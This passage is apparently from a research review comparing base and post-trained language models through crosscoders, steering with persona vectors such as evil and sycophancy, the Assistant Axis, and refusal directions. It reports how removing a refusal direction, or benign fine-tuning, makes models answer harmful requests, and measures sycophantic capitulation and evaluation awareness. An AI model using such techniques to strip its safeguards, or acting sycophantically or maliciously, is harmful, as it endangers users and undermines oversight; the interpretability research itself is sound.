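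The ORPO result may partly reflect damage to the model, because that training cut the Llama model's score on a standard conversation test from 6.33 to 2.12. The contrast between methods is still useful, since a feature can remain while its direction changes, a possibility missing from much of the debate about new and old features. In Gemma's BatchTopK crosscoder, 39% of the shared features have base and chat directions with a cosine similarity of 0.9 or less. For those features, a steering vector taken from the base model would differ somewhat from the chat model's direction.

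### Reuse or creation

Each of these tools is biased towards finding either reused or new features. A base-model dictionary can describe a chat model only with base-model features, so it tends to produce evidence for reuse. L1 crosscoders are biased towards finding new features, for the reasons Minder and colleagues found. Their BatchTopK crosscoder is biased towards reuse, because a shared feature can reduce the error in both models. For example, a shared feature that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model lowers it by 1.2 in total, so it is selected ahead of a chat-only feature that lowers it by 1.0 in one model. Minder and colleagues tried to remove this bias by giving each model its own quota of active features. The number of chat-only features rose, but most of the added features were split copies of shared concepts, and no more features passed the latent scaling test.

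Other designs set the number of exclusive features in advance. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserve a fixed share of the dictionary, 5% in their main experiment, for features that can reconstruct only one model's activations. On artificial data with known concepts, this method recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, but it also produced more false positives. They accept the false positives because an auditor looking for dangerous changes would rather check a false alarm than miss a real one. Since the number of exclusive features is chosen beforehand, it isn't evidence of how many new concepts exist.

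Fine-tuning an existing dictionary is a compromise between reusing it unchanged and training a new one. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, 2024) takes a dictionary trained before the model was fine-tuned and trains it further to track how each old feature changes. This keeps a link to the base model's concepts that a crosscoder trained from scratch lacks.

The feature counts favor reuse. About 85% of the features in Gemma's BatchTopK crosscoder are shared and fewer than 0.2% are chat-only, a gap that a preference for shared features is unlikely to explain alone. For safety, though, the number of chat-only features matters less than what they do, and several of them are triggers for refusal. The base model may already represent bombs, harm and refusing, and post-training may combine these representations into a signal to refuse a particular user's request. Whether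 that combination counts as a new concept is partly a matter of definition.

Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate new features from old ones that have become active in new places. Latent scaling uses only tokens where the feature is active, so it would misclassify a base-model concept as chat-specific if the base model represented it only on other text. If the 134 features were old concepts in new places, the dictionary should also contain shared or base-only features pointing the same way. Minder and colleagues found none with a cosine similarity above 0.9, which counts against this explanation, but the old concepts could still be missing from the dictionary or spread over several features. A more direct test would measure how strongly the base model's activations extend along each of the 134 directions over a large and varied body of text.

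## Steering tuned models with trait directions from the base model

Steering directly tests whether representations shared with the base model still affect the tuned model's output. Researchers add a direction from the base model to the tuned model's activations and check whether the generated text changes. Sparse autoencoders reused from the base model and crosscoders show only how much the two models' activations overlap.

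In the most detailed test of this kind, directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy taken from a base model at the end of pretraining still pushed the fully tuned model towards each trait. Their effects were about an eighth to three fifths as large as those of the tuned model's own directions. Directions from the first 1% of pretraining did much worse, except for sycophancy.

### What a successful push proves

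Steering is a causal test because the researcher changes the activations and leaves the prompt and the weights alone. For a small push, the change in a model's average trait score $s$ is roughly

$$\Delta s \approx c\,\mu\,(g \cdot \hat{v})$$

where $\hat{v}$ is the steering vector shrunk to length one, $\mu$ is the average length of an activation and $c$ is the strength of the push. The vector $g$ records how fast the score rises as the activation moves in each direction, and the steered model's later layers determine it. A base-model vector therefore steers the tuned model if it extends at least partly along the tuned model's $g$.

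The part of a steering vector orthogonal to $g$ hardly affects steering. Suppose two steering vectors each have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with $g$ and have nothing else in common. They steer equally well, but the cosine between them is only $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$. Successful transfer therefore proves that the base model's direction contains something the tuned model's later layers respond to, but not that the two models represent a trait with the same direction.

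A steering result needs a control, because adding any large enough vector changes the text. The usual control is a random vector of the same length. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of how models represent the assistant and other characters, uses a stricter one. A vector added to the residual stream persists through later layers by default, so if it points partly along a trait axis, it raises later readings on that axis even if no layer uses it. The study estimates this passive effect from random features with the same cosine similarity to the axis, and counts only the excess as an active contribution.

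Failure to steer a model is weaker evidence than success, because the model may be capable of a behaviour that a vector extracted from its activations fails to produce. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compared extracted vectors with vectors trained to produce a behaviour, across nine behaviours and 18 models. The trained vectors scored 0.68 on average and the best extracted ones 0.17. The two kinds did equally well at making models write in bullet points, but the extracted vectors did nothing useful for writing in French or like a pirate.

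### Llama 2 in 2023

An early comparison, Nina Panickssery's *Comparing representation vectors between llama 2 base and chat* (2023), used the 7-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2. Panickssery gave both models multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as sycophancy and power-seeking, each followed by an answer letter. The vector at each layer was the average activation on letters that chose the behaviour minus the average on letters that rejected it. The base and chat vectors were almost identical in the earliest layers. Their similarity then fell, but for some behaviours it rose again to about 0.9 around layer 11.

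Later that year, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues added the base model's vectors to the chat model in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). They studied seven behaviours, including sycophancy, survival instinct and refusal. The effects carried over, most strongly at layers 10 to 15. The base and chat vectors also had a peak in similarity between layers 7 and 15. The researchers concluded that training on human feedback had changed the representations in these layers less than in others.

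The two peaks are suggestive, but the chat model's own vectors also worked best around layer 13, so the peak in transfer may partly reflect where Llama 2 is easiest to steer. Dividing the base vector's effect at each layer by the effect of the chat model's own vector would separate the two explanations. The near-perfect similarity in the earliest layers is probably uninformative, because the behaviours became separable in the activations only about a third of the way through the layers. Before that, the vectors may have contained little more than differences between answer letters.

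In newer models, the similarity between base and tuned directions varies widely. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) extracted vectors for speaking in analogies from base and instruction-tuned models. The best match across all combinations of layers had a cosine similarity above 0.93 in Qwen pairs but below 0.66 in Gemma pairs. The paper concludes that tuning left Qwen's pathway for analogies intact and built a new one in Gemma. The claim about Gemma goes too far, because vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.66 can easily share the component that produces the steering effect.

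*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared a direction for recognising tests across the stages of Olmo's post-training. The base model's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.72 with the tuned models' directions at 7 billion parameters and 0.83 at 32 billion. Among the tuned stages, the similarity was at least 0.998. Nearly all of the change therefore came during supervised fine-tuning, with very little during preference training or reinforcement learning.

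### Persona vectors from a base model

Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced persona vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) through the training of OLMo-3-7B. They used 17 checkpoints, or saved copies of the model, the first from 4.2 billion tokens into pretraining and the last from the end of pretraining, at about 6.1 trillion tokens.

Researchers usually extract a persona vector by giving a chat model a system prompt, a standing instruction to behave in a certain way. Base models have not learned to follow such instructions, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues had the model continue text about a character called Alex. For the evil vector, they described Alex as either malicious or ethical, then began a sentence about what Alex would do in a situation such as finding a neighbour's wallet. They combined five pairs of descriptions with 20 situations to produce 100 prompts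 for each version of the character. GPT-4.1-mini scored every continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The researchers kept continuations that scored above 50 on both and computed the difference in means over the words the base model had written.

They scaled each push to the activations of the model they were steering. For most traits in the base model, $c$ was 0.5, so the push was half as long as a typical activation. A push of that size at right angles to an activation turns it by about 27 degrees. Galichin and colleagues used a similar gap, 26 degrees, to pick out tokens where base and chat models diverge, so these pushes are not subtle. They measured the effect of steering as the rise in the average trait score over ten replies to each of 20 neutral prompts.

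The first two checkpoints gave no usable vectors, because their text was incoherent or did not express the traits. At 12.6 billion tokens, which the researchers put at 0.22% of pretraining, vectors for three traits steered the checkpoint they came from, raising scores by 9.7 points for evil, 12.1 for sycophancy and 16.9 for impoliteness. Humour came later and stayed weak, with a rise of 5.3 points at the end of pretraining. The traits might exist even earlier, since this method can find them only once the model writes coherently.

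Random directions of the same length had little effect at the five checkpoints tested, as did vectors made from the same replies with the trait labels shuffled. The real vectors' effects were three to ten times as large. Most of the controls for sycophancy lowered the score. This is good evidence that the vectors carry something specific to each trait in the base model. However, the researchers ran these controls only on the checkpoints the vectors came from, not on the tuned models.

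### Adding them to the tuned models

The tuned models had been through a lot of training. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the supervised stage of OLMo 3's Instruct version started from the reasoning version's supervised model and added about 2.2 million examples without reasoning. This was followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO) on about 260,000 pairs of answers, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards (RLVR).

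The table compares the rise in trait score from adding the final base model's vector with the rise from adding the fully tuned model's own vector.

| Trait | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After RLVR | After RLVR, own vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | +16.5 | +24.0 | +12.6 | +11.3 | +19.4 |
| Sycophantic | +16.2 | +9.8 | +7.7 | +7.1 | +20.1 |
| Impolite | +38.1 | +20.0 | +10.3 | +9.6 | +20.6 |
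| Humorous | +5.3 | +6.4 | +3.2 | +1.2 | +8.6 |

All the transfer effects are statistically significant. In the fully tuned model, the base vector has 58% of the effect of the model's own vector for evil, 35% for sycophantic, 47% for impolite and 13% for humorous. These percentages are rough because the two impolite vectors used different layers and strengths, and the prompt format may also have differed between the two tests.

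When Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered the base model toward evil, the evil scores of one set of replies rose by 11.2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 26.5. If one reply in eight scored 90 and the rest stayed at zero, the average would be about 11 and the standard deviation about 30. The steered model may be writing a few very malicious replies among many ordinary ones, which is worse for safety than a uniform shift with the same average.

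The researchers conclude that post-training suppresses traits mainly at the DPO stage. The evidence for evil is consistent with this conclusion. All 15 base-model evil vectors, taken from different checkpoints, steer the model less after DPO than before it. The effect of the tuned model's own evil vector also falls, from 32.3 to 17.2 points.

*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) reports a related change at the same training stage. In its test, a coin flip decides whether the assistant gets a harmful or a harmless task, and the model predicts the result. In the Instruct version of OLMo 3, a bias towards the harmless outcome first appears after DPO. The reasoning version also goes through DPO but does not develop the bias, so DPO alone cannot be responsible.

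The claim is much weaker for sycophancy. The effect of each tuned model's own vector falls from 41.5 to 26.1 points at DPO, but 13 of the 15 base-model vectors steer the model towards sycophancy slightly more after DPO than before. The final base vector in the table is one of the two exceptions.

Without steering, the model also becomes more sycophantic during DPO. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked OLMo-3-7B factual questions and then told it that its correct answers were wrong. The model gave in 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after DPO. The researchers traced most of the rise to training pairs in which Qwen3-32B had written the preferred answer and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one. Qwen3-32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Training on the same pairs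 with the preferences reversed cut the rate to 0.6%.

The steering study scored sycophancy as a broad tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and giving in to pressure is only one kind. It measured the effect of steering as a difference from the unsteered model, which can shrink because the unsteered score has gone up. A weaker response to steering therefore does not necessarily mean a weaker tendency.

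### How much of the direction persists

Moskvoretskii and colleagues write that "the same direction persists across all alignment stages". They base this claim partly on vectors from very early in pretraining. The next table shows how those vectors affect the fully tuned model.

| Tokens of pretraining | Evil | Sycophantic | Impolite | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.6 billion | +0.09 | +4.71 | +0.79 | no vector |
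| 83.9 billion | +3.37 | +4.12 | +0.05 | +0.02 |
| 415 billion | +2.07 | +7.18 | +1.22 | +0.19 |
| 2.97 trillion | +4.79 | +11.09 | +6.31 | +1.31 |
| 5.93 trillion | +8.03 | +9.76 | +6.92 | +1.41 |
| 6.08 trillion | +11.30 | +7.11 | +9.61 | +1.15 |

The earliest evil vector has a statistically significant effect on the finished assistant, but it raises the score by less than a tenth of a point out of 100, compared with 9.7 points on the checkpoint it came from. The first impolite vector with a significant effect comes from almost halfway through pretraining. Only the sycophancy results support the claim that the first usable vectors still steer the finished assistant.

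The geometry is puzzling too. The earliest vectors have a cosine of only about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of pretraining. This is far from chance, because two random directions in OLMo-3-7B's 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{4096} = 0.016$. But it leaves an angle of about 73 degrees. If $u$ is a unit vector at right angles to the final direction, then

$$\hat{v}_{\text{early}} = 0.3\,\hat{v}_{\text{final}} + 0.95\,u$$

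Only $0.3^2 = 9\%$ of the early vector's squared length lies along the final direction, and the other 91% points elsewhere.

If the tuned model responds only to the final direction, an early vector should have 30% of the final vector's effect. Alternatively, both vectors could be imprecise estimates of a third direction that the later layers respond to. If each had a cosine of 0.55 with that direction and the two were otherwise unrelated, the cosine between them would be $0.55^2 = 0.30$, as observed, and they would steer equally well.

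Neither account fits all the traits. In the fully tuned model, the earliest vector has 66% of the final vector's effect for sycophancy, 8% for impoliteness and less than 1% for evil. The similarity of 0.3 is approximate, and sycophancy may start higher, since its vectors move least during pretraining in a two-dimensional plot. For evil, a weak push in the right direction may have almost no effect below some threshold, or the 91% of the early vector unrelated to the final one may counteract it. Researchers could test these explanations by splitting an early vector into the part that matches the final vector and the part that doesn't, then steering with each separately.

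Vectors from neighbouring checkpoints are very similar throughout, which the researchers take as a sign that the direction persists. But small changes can add up over the 14 steps between the first and last of the 15 usable checkpoints. If each step turned the vector in a new direction and left a cosine of 0.92 with the previous vector, the first and last vectors would have a cosine of $0.92^{14} = 0.31$.

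Two vectors for the same trait can have a low cosine even when they come from the same model. The researchers extracted evil vectors from the final base model using short dialogues and stories as well as descriptions. The three kinds of vector had cosines below 0.5 with one another, but each raised the evil score on the other kinds of prompt. On average, the vectors from descriptions, dialogues and stories raised it by 12.8, 9.9 and 12.2 points. The vectors could be imprecise estimates of one underlying direction, or the model could have several distinct directions that all lead to malicious text.

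The content of the trait also changes. Cruelty for pleasure became more common early in pretraining among the evil continuations used to make the vectors. In the sycophantic ones, avoiding a direct challenge to a problematic view became less common. A persona vector is an average over what the model writes when asked to play the character, so a vector from an early checkpoint partly represents a different character.

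The early vectors thus suggest only that some shared component forms early and survives for some traits. The final base model's vectors are more relevant to whether tools transfer, because post-training starts from that model. These vectors steer the tuned model on all four traits.

### The replication on Apertus

Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the study on Apertus-8B, an open multilingual model with a different training recipe. Its earliest available checkpoint comes after 210 billion tokens, or 1.4% of pretraining, so they could not confirm that traits form within the first fraction of a percent.

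Vectors from the end of pretraining raised the fully tuned Apertus model's scores by 29.8 points for sycophancy and 28.7 for impoliteness, but only 4.5 for evil. The first two effects are much larger than in OLMo 3, and the researchers describe Apertus as less suppressed. However, they chose the steering strength $c$ separately for the tuned model, using 0.7 for impoliteness, compared with 0.15 in the base model, and 0.5 for sycophancy, compared with 0.2. Steering more than four times as strongly raised impoliteness only slightly more than the 21.6 points seen in the base model. The directions still work in the tuned model, but it may be considerably less sensitive to them.

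The evil results are also hard to compare across checkpoints, because vectors from the first six checkpoints used a $c$ of 0.6 and later ones used 0.4 or 0.3. Even at the higher strength, the vector from the earliest checkpoint raised the score by only 2.6 points. Developers have more reason to train away evil than any other trait, so its weaker transfer in Apertus could be a real effect of safety training, but two model families are too few to establish a pattern.

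### Steering base models with the Assistant Axis

The test can also run in the other direction. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that measures how closely a chat model keeps to its usual assistant character. They had models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations over the replies for each role. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the average for the ordinary assistant and the average over the roles:

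$$a = \bar{h}_{\text{assistant}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \bar{h}_r$$

where each $\bar{h}_r$ comes from replies in which the model fully played the role. Pushing a chat model away from the assistant end makes it likelier to lose its identity as an AI. When Qwen 3 32B had the role of an economist and a push in that direction, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Pushing towards the assistant end made models less likely to comply with harmful requests that rely on role-play.

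Lu and colleagues tested whether post-training had created this axis by taking it from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and adding it to the base versions. They gave the base models openings such as "My job is to" and collected 400 completions of each opening at each steering strength. Steering towards the assistant produced completions that more often described therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and less often a spiritual or religious purpose. The imagined speakers also more often described themselves as friendly and kind.

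The chat models' axis evidently has a similar effect on the base models' later layers. But its meaning there is partly different, because it brings out helpful *people*. Lu and colleagues suggest that the axis became associated with being an AI during post-training.

The reverse test is also less precise than the tests on OLMo 3, because the researchers did not fix a trait in advance. They chose the categories after summarising what the models had written, and they report only some of the categories that shifted. With dozens of possible categories, some would shift under steering in almost any direction. The shift towards supportive professions is unlikely to be due to chance, because it appeared in both models and matches the roles nearest the assistant in the chat models. The smaller personality changes differed between the two models and are weaker evidence.

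### When the chat model writes the text

Lu and colleagues also compared how the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 27B represent the whole range of roles. In each model, they computed the principal components, the directions along which the role vectors vary most. The top three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with their counterparts in the other model. The vectors for individual roles were even more similar, with cosines all above 0.99. They take this as a sign that the main differences between characters are already present in base models.

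The researchers ran the base model over replies that the chat model had written in each role. When both models read a ghost's speech, their activations can be similar because the words are the same. The experiment shows that the base model represents differences between characters in nearly the same directions as the chat model when it reads about them, but not that it would produce these characters itself or that its own characters would vary along the same axes. The ordinary assistant also falls at one end of the base model's main axis, but this doesn't resolve either question, because the base model was reading an assistant's replies.

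The cosines above 0.99 are also weaker evidence than they seem if they compare role vectors that still include their common average. As with the raw similarities in Chopra's fine-tuning experiments, a large shared part can hide differences in the rest. If the part common to all roles made up 95% of the squared length, role-specific parts with a cosine of only 0.8 would still give an overall cosine of 0.99.

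The components are more informative, because the researchers did subtract the average role before computing them, and their similarity is accordingly lower.

The Alex prompts avoid this problem because the base model writes the text itself, so its activations reflect how it produces a character rather than how it reads one written by someone else. Using the same method on Lu and colleagues' 275 roles would produce a base-model axis to compare with the chat model's.

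### Vectors trained to change behaviour

Training steering vectors on a base model is another way to test what it already has. *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes vectors for every layer of Qwen3-4B-Base, trained on example conversations while the model's weights stayed frozen. With as few as 1,250 conversations and 276,000 trained numbers, the base model answered questions, referred to itself as an AI assistant and kept up a conversation for six to eight exchanges before it began writing the user's turns itself. On a simple test of 25 tasks, its score approached that of the official chat version.

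This base model therefore needs little added to it to become an assistant. But the vectors were trained on real assistant conversations, so they could supply some of the behaviour themselves. Similarly, a crosscoder feature in Kassem and colleagues' experiments made an untouched model agree with a false fact about baking. An extracted vector is better evidence of what a model already represents, because nobody optimised it to change the output.

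Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) compared transfer in both directions in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*. They used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to train vectors for base and instruction-tuned models, then swapped the vectors. A transfer score of 1 means that the borrowed vectors improved accuracy as much as the model's own, and 0 means no improvement.

| Model family | Base vectors in tuned model | Tuned vectors in base model |
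|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.28 |

In all three model families, steering vectors transfer better from the base model to the tuned model than from the tuned model to the base model. If post-training had only rotated the relevant directions, vectors should transfer about equally well both ways.

Part of the explanation may be that a base model's vectors help it begin and lay out a solution, in addition to anything they contribute to the reasoning. When Sinii and colleagues trained a vector for only the last layer of a Qwen mathematics model, it worked mostly by making the reply begin with the word "To". Adding that word to the prompt, without steering, gave about three quarters of the same gain. An instruction-tuned model already does much of this formatting, so its vectors can leave it out and then lack something the base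 model needs.

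## The refusal direction in base and chat models

Safety training teaches refusal directly, so refusal is a harder test of transfer than sycophancy or humour. Base models refuse some harmful requests, and in some families the chat model's refusal direction also controls refusal in the base model. But the base model's refusal vector usually has little effect in the chat model. This is probably because base models already recognise harmful requests, and post-training mostly changes how they respond.

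### One direction for refusal

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that a single direction largely controls whether a chat model refuses. This direction is the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing it from a model's activations made the model answer requests it would normally decline, and adding more of it made the model decline harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues assumed that models learn to refuse only during fine-tuning.

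The refusal direction is less general than it first seemed. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts prompts by whether they are harmful and whether the model refused them. The usual direction is computed by comparing refused harmful requests with answered benign ones. It has a cosine similarity of 0.68 with a direction computed from refused and answered *harmful* requests, but only 0.39 with one computed from refused and answered *benign* requests. The usual direction therefore seems to mix the harmfulness of a request with refusal. This complicates any comparison with a base model, because base models seldom refuse and the same method may then measure mostly harmfulness.

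### Base models that refuse

Later in 2024, researchers gave 100 harmful requests to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and LLaMA 1 7B. On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and the chat models refused 90%. Many refusals from the base versions of Gemma and Qwen read much like a chat model's, so these two models were not simply failing to answer. The 48% is a rough figure, because the researchers counted as a refusal any reply that opened with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", and because small changes to a prompt can change a base model's replies a lot.

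They then computed refusal directions from the base and chat versions of each model and tested them on the base version. Adding either direction made the base models refuse over 88% of the harmful requests. In Gemma and Qwen, removing the direction almost stopped the base model from refusing. The researchers concluded that post-training had strengthened a mechanism these two base models already used.

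LLaMA 1 was different. Its base version refused about half of the harmful requests in short, blunt sentences, while its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. Adding the base model's own refusal direction often produced what the researchers call "incompetent refusals", in which the model claims not to understand the request or know how to help. Removing that direction did not stop either the base model or Vicuna from refusing.

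### Chatbot transcripts in the training data

The shared direction in Gemma and Qwen may not be evidence of what a model learns from ordinary human text. Both models came out after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and web text since then includes many chatbot conversations, some with refusals. Their base versions may have learned to refuse from the responses of another company's safety-trained chatbot.

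Developers also add such material on purpose. Alibaba trained the base version of Qwen 2 partly on instruction data and on text generated by earlier Qwen models, and may have done something similar for Qwen 1.5. Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's training data, which could make refusals a larger share of the remaining replies to harmful requests. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a collection of harmful web pages rewritten as dialogues in which the assistant declines and explains why, so a base model trained on that collection has, in effect, already had safety training.

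LLaMA 1 is a useful check because its developers collected its web data before ChatGPT's release. Pythia 12B, an open model trained on the Pile, is another. Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests in a plain user-and-assistant format. When the prompt also described the assistant as helpful, detailed and polite, it refused all of them, though many of these refusals were incompetent. Other researchers got refusals from the base version of Llama 2 7B, whose training data ends in September 2022.

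So a base model can refuse without having read chatbot transcripts. It predicts what the character in the prompt would write, and people were writing "Sorry, I can't help with that" online long before chatbots. But this doesn't show that such a model refuses in the same way as a chat model. The transcripts could still explain why the base and chat versions of Gemma and Qwen share a refusal direction while those of LLaMA 1 do not. LLaMA 1 is also older and less capable than Gemma 2 9B, and three models are too few to separate these explanations. Training one base model twice, with and without the transcripts, would show whether they cause the difference.

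### What carries over in Llama and Mistral

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared refusal with factual knowledge, truthfulness and confidence. The experiments mainly used Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, each in its base version, the developer's instruct version and a version with only supervised fine-tuning.

To find where a model stores facts, Du and colleagues copied one activation from its run on a true statement into its run on a false statement. If the answer moved from "FALSE" to "TRUE", that layer and token mattered. The resulting maps for Llama's base and instruct versions correlated at 0.98 or more on all seven sets of statements. Activations copied from the base model into the post-trained model nearly always worked, but copies in the other direction often failed. Du and colleagues infer that post-training keeps the old representations of facts and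 adds new ones. The reasoning vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained showed the same asymmetry.

The truthfulness direction is the difference in means between true and false statements. On six sets of statements, Du and colleagues used it to classify the instruct model's activations. The base model's direction was right between 81% and 99% of the time, and the instruct model's own direction between 82% and 99%. They also steered with it and measured the effect on false statements as

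$$\text{IE} = \frac{\tilde{P} - P}{1 - P}$$

where $P$ is the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE" before steering, and $\tilde{P}$ is the same difference afterwards. If steering raises it from −0.8 to 0.82, the effect is $1.62/1.8 = 0.9$, or 90% of the largest possible change. They scored the reverse change, from true to false, in the same way. In the instruct model, the base direction scored between 0.66 and 0.90, and the model's own direction between 0.62 and 0.88. Truthfulness is thus one of the clearest cases of transfer, at least for simple factual statements.

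Entropy neurons make a model more or less confident without changing which token it ranks first. Of the ten identified in each model, between eight and ten were the same before and after post-training. Post-trained models do differ from base models in confidence, so something other than these neurons must cause the difference.

Refusal transferred much less well. The table shows the percentage of requests each model refused when either its own refusal direction or the base model's was removed (for harmful requests) or added (for harmless ones).

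| Model | Harmful, unchanged | Own direction removed | Base direction removed | Harmless, unchanged | Own direction added | Base direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning only | 99 | 79 | 99 | 1 | 100 | 85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 98 | 1 | 95 | 0 | 100 | 8 |
| Gemma 2 9B chat | 98 | 0 | 87 | 2 | 75 | 9 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B chat | 85 | 4 | 13 | 3 | 68 | 27 |

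Du and colleagues conclude that the base direction has "limited forward transferability". This fits Llama Instruct and Gemma, but not Qwen. Removing the base direction cut the Qwen chat model's refusals from 85% to 13%, which is 89% of the reduction from removing the chat model's own direction. The earlier evidence that a base-model dictionary can capture refusal, given enough chat data, came from this same small Qwen model, which may be an unusually favourable case.

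The fine-tuned Llama is another partial exception. Adding the base direction made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, compared with 8% for Llama Instruct. Du and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning leaves a model prone to refuse and that later preference training reduces this tendency. However, the two models come from separate training recipes rather than successive stages of one. The first was trained on the open Tülu 3 data, and Meta trained the second, so any difference between the recipes could explain the gap in refusals.

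The refusal directions from these two post-trained models were more interchangeable with each other than with the base model's. Removing the Tülu model's direction from Llama Instruct cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 36%. Both training recipes may have built on the same thing in the base model, which the base model's own refusal direction doesn't capture. Or both may have used refusals that begin with the same few words. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) offers some support for the second explanation. It reports that in a small OLMo 2 model, training on the first tokens of refusals partly accounts for the resulting direction.

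The tests that add a direction also don't correct for scale, because Du and colleagues added each vector at its original length. This could explain some of the low numbers in the last column. It can't explain why removing the direction failed in Gemma and Llama Instruct, because removal depends only on where a vector points.

### Why refusal might transfer worse than truthfulness

Part of the difference may come from the measurements. Du and colleagues tested truthfulness with the same plain statements in every model, but for refusal they used each chat model's official template and a different format for most base models. Their procedure also picked the layer and token that worked best in each model. For Llama, it chose the last token of the prompt in the instruct version and the fourth from last in the base version. Layer and token position can't be the whole explanation, though, because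 in Gemma both directions came from the last token at the same layer and the base direction still failed.

Another reason is that a base model judges true and false statements much as a chat model does, but it doesn't refuse nearly as often. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 21% of the harmful requests in this test, compared with 98% for the instruct version. Suppose that harm and refusing have separate directions at right angles, and that both survive post-training unchanged. Let the first coordinate measure harm and the second measure refusing. If the base model responds strongly to harm and rarely refuses, while the chat model does both, their difference-in-means directions might be

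$$d_{\text{base}} = (3, 1), \qquad d_{\text{chat}} = (3, 9)$$

The two models' refusal directions have a cosine of $18/30 = 0.6$. Each concept has the same direction in both models, so the refusal directions differ only because the models combine the two concepts in different proportions.

The example also produces the asymmetry between the two kinds of transfer. Removing the component along $d_{\text{chat}}$ from the base model's response $(3, 1)$ gives $(2.4, -0.8)$, so the push towards refusing is gone. Removing the component along $d_{\text{base}}$ from the chat model's response $(3, 9)$ gives $(-2.4, 7.2)$, which still has 80% of the push. The results in Gemma 2 9B were roughly similar. Removing the chat model's direction stopped the base model from refusing, but the chat model still refused 87% of harmful requests after the base model's direction was removed. This explanation assumes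 that the model represents harm and refusal separately, which researchers have tested directly.

### Recognising harm

Base models distinguish harmful requests from ordinary ones. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, trained simple classifiers to tell the two apart from the activations of base and chat models in five families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. After the first few layers, the classifiers were over 95% accurate for both kinds of model.

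The base and chat models differed in their middle layers. Zhou and colleagues converted activations from these layers into the tokens they would predict if the model stopped there. In the chat version of Llama 2 7B, malicious requests led to negative or apologetic words and normal requests to positive ones. The base version gave the same sort of word, such as "answer", for both. This suggests that post-training connects a distinction the base model already makes to the model's reply.

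The 95% figure may overstate how well base models distinguish malicious requests from normal ones. The malicious requests came from public test sets, but GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the normal ones, so a classifier could do well by recognising the style of those two models. Zhou and colleagues also trained a new classifier for each model they tested. High accuracy in both base and chat models shows that each represents the distinction, but not that they represent it along the same direction.

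*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) found two different directions in chat models. One represents harmfulness and comes from the last token of the user's request. The other controls refusal and comes from the last token of the chat template, just before the reply. At the first position, activations cluster by whether the request is harmful. At the second, they cluster by whether the model will refuse, so a harmful request that the model will answer sits among the harmless ones.

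Adding either direction can make a model refuse, so the researchers needed a test to distinguish the two directions. They followed each harmless request with the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and had the model answer "Certainly" or "No". The forum post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, which summarizes the same work, reports that adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

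The first half of this result is stronger than the second. Adding the harmfulness direction made the model call a harmless request harmful, which a tendency to refuse would not do on its own. The second half is less clear because "No" is also a typical way to begin a refusal. The refusal direction might have left the model's judgement unchanged, or pushed the model towards the word "No" whatever its judgement was.

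Training can also make a model refuse less without much changing how it represents harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues found this when they fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, tested it on a much larger scale, with 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. All the training data were harmless, but compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 versions.

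They trained linear classifiers on each original chat model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. This is a stricter test than training a new classifier each time, because it fails if the distinction has moved to another direction. They measured how well a classifier's scores separate the two kinds of request with

$$d' = \frac{\text{mean score on harmful} - \text{mean score on harmless}}{\text{standard deviation within each group}}$$

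and divided the fine-tuned model's $d'$ by the original model's. A ratio of 1 means that the old classifier works as well as before.

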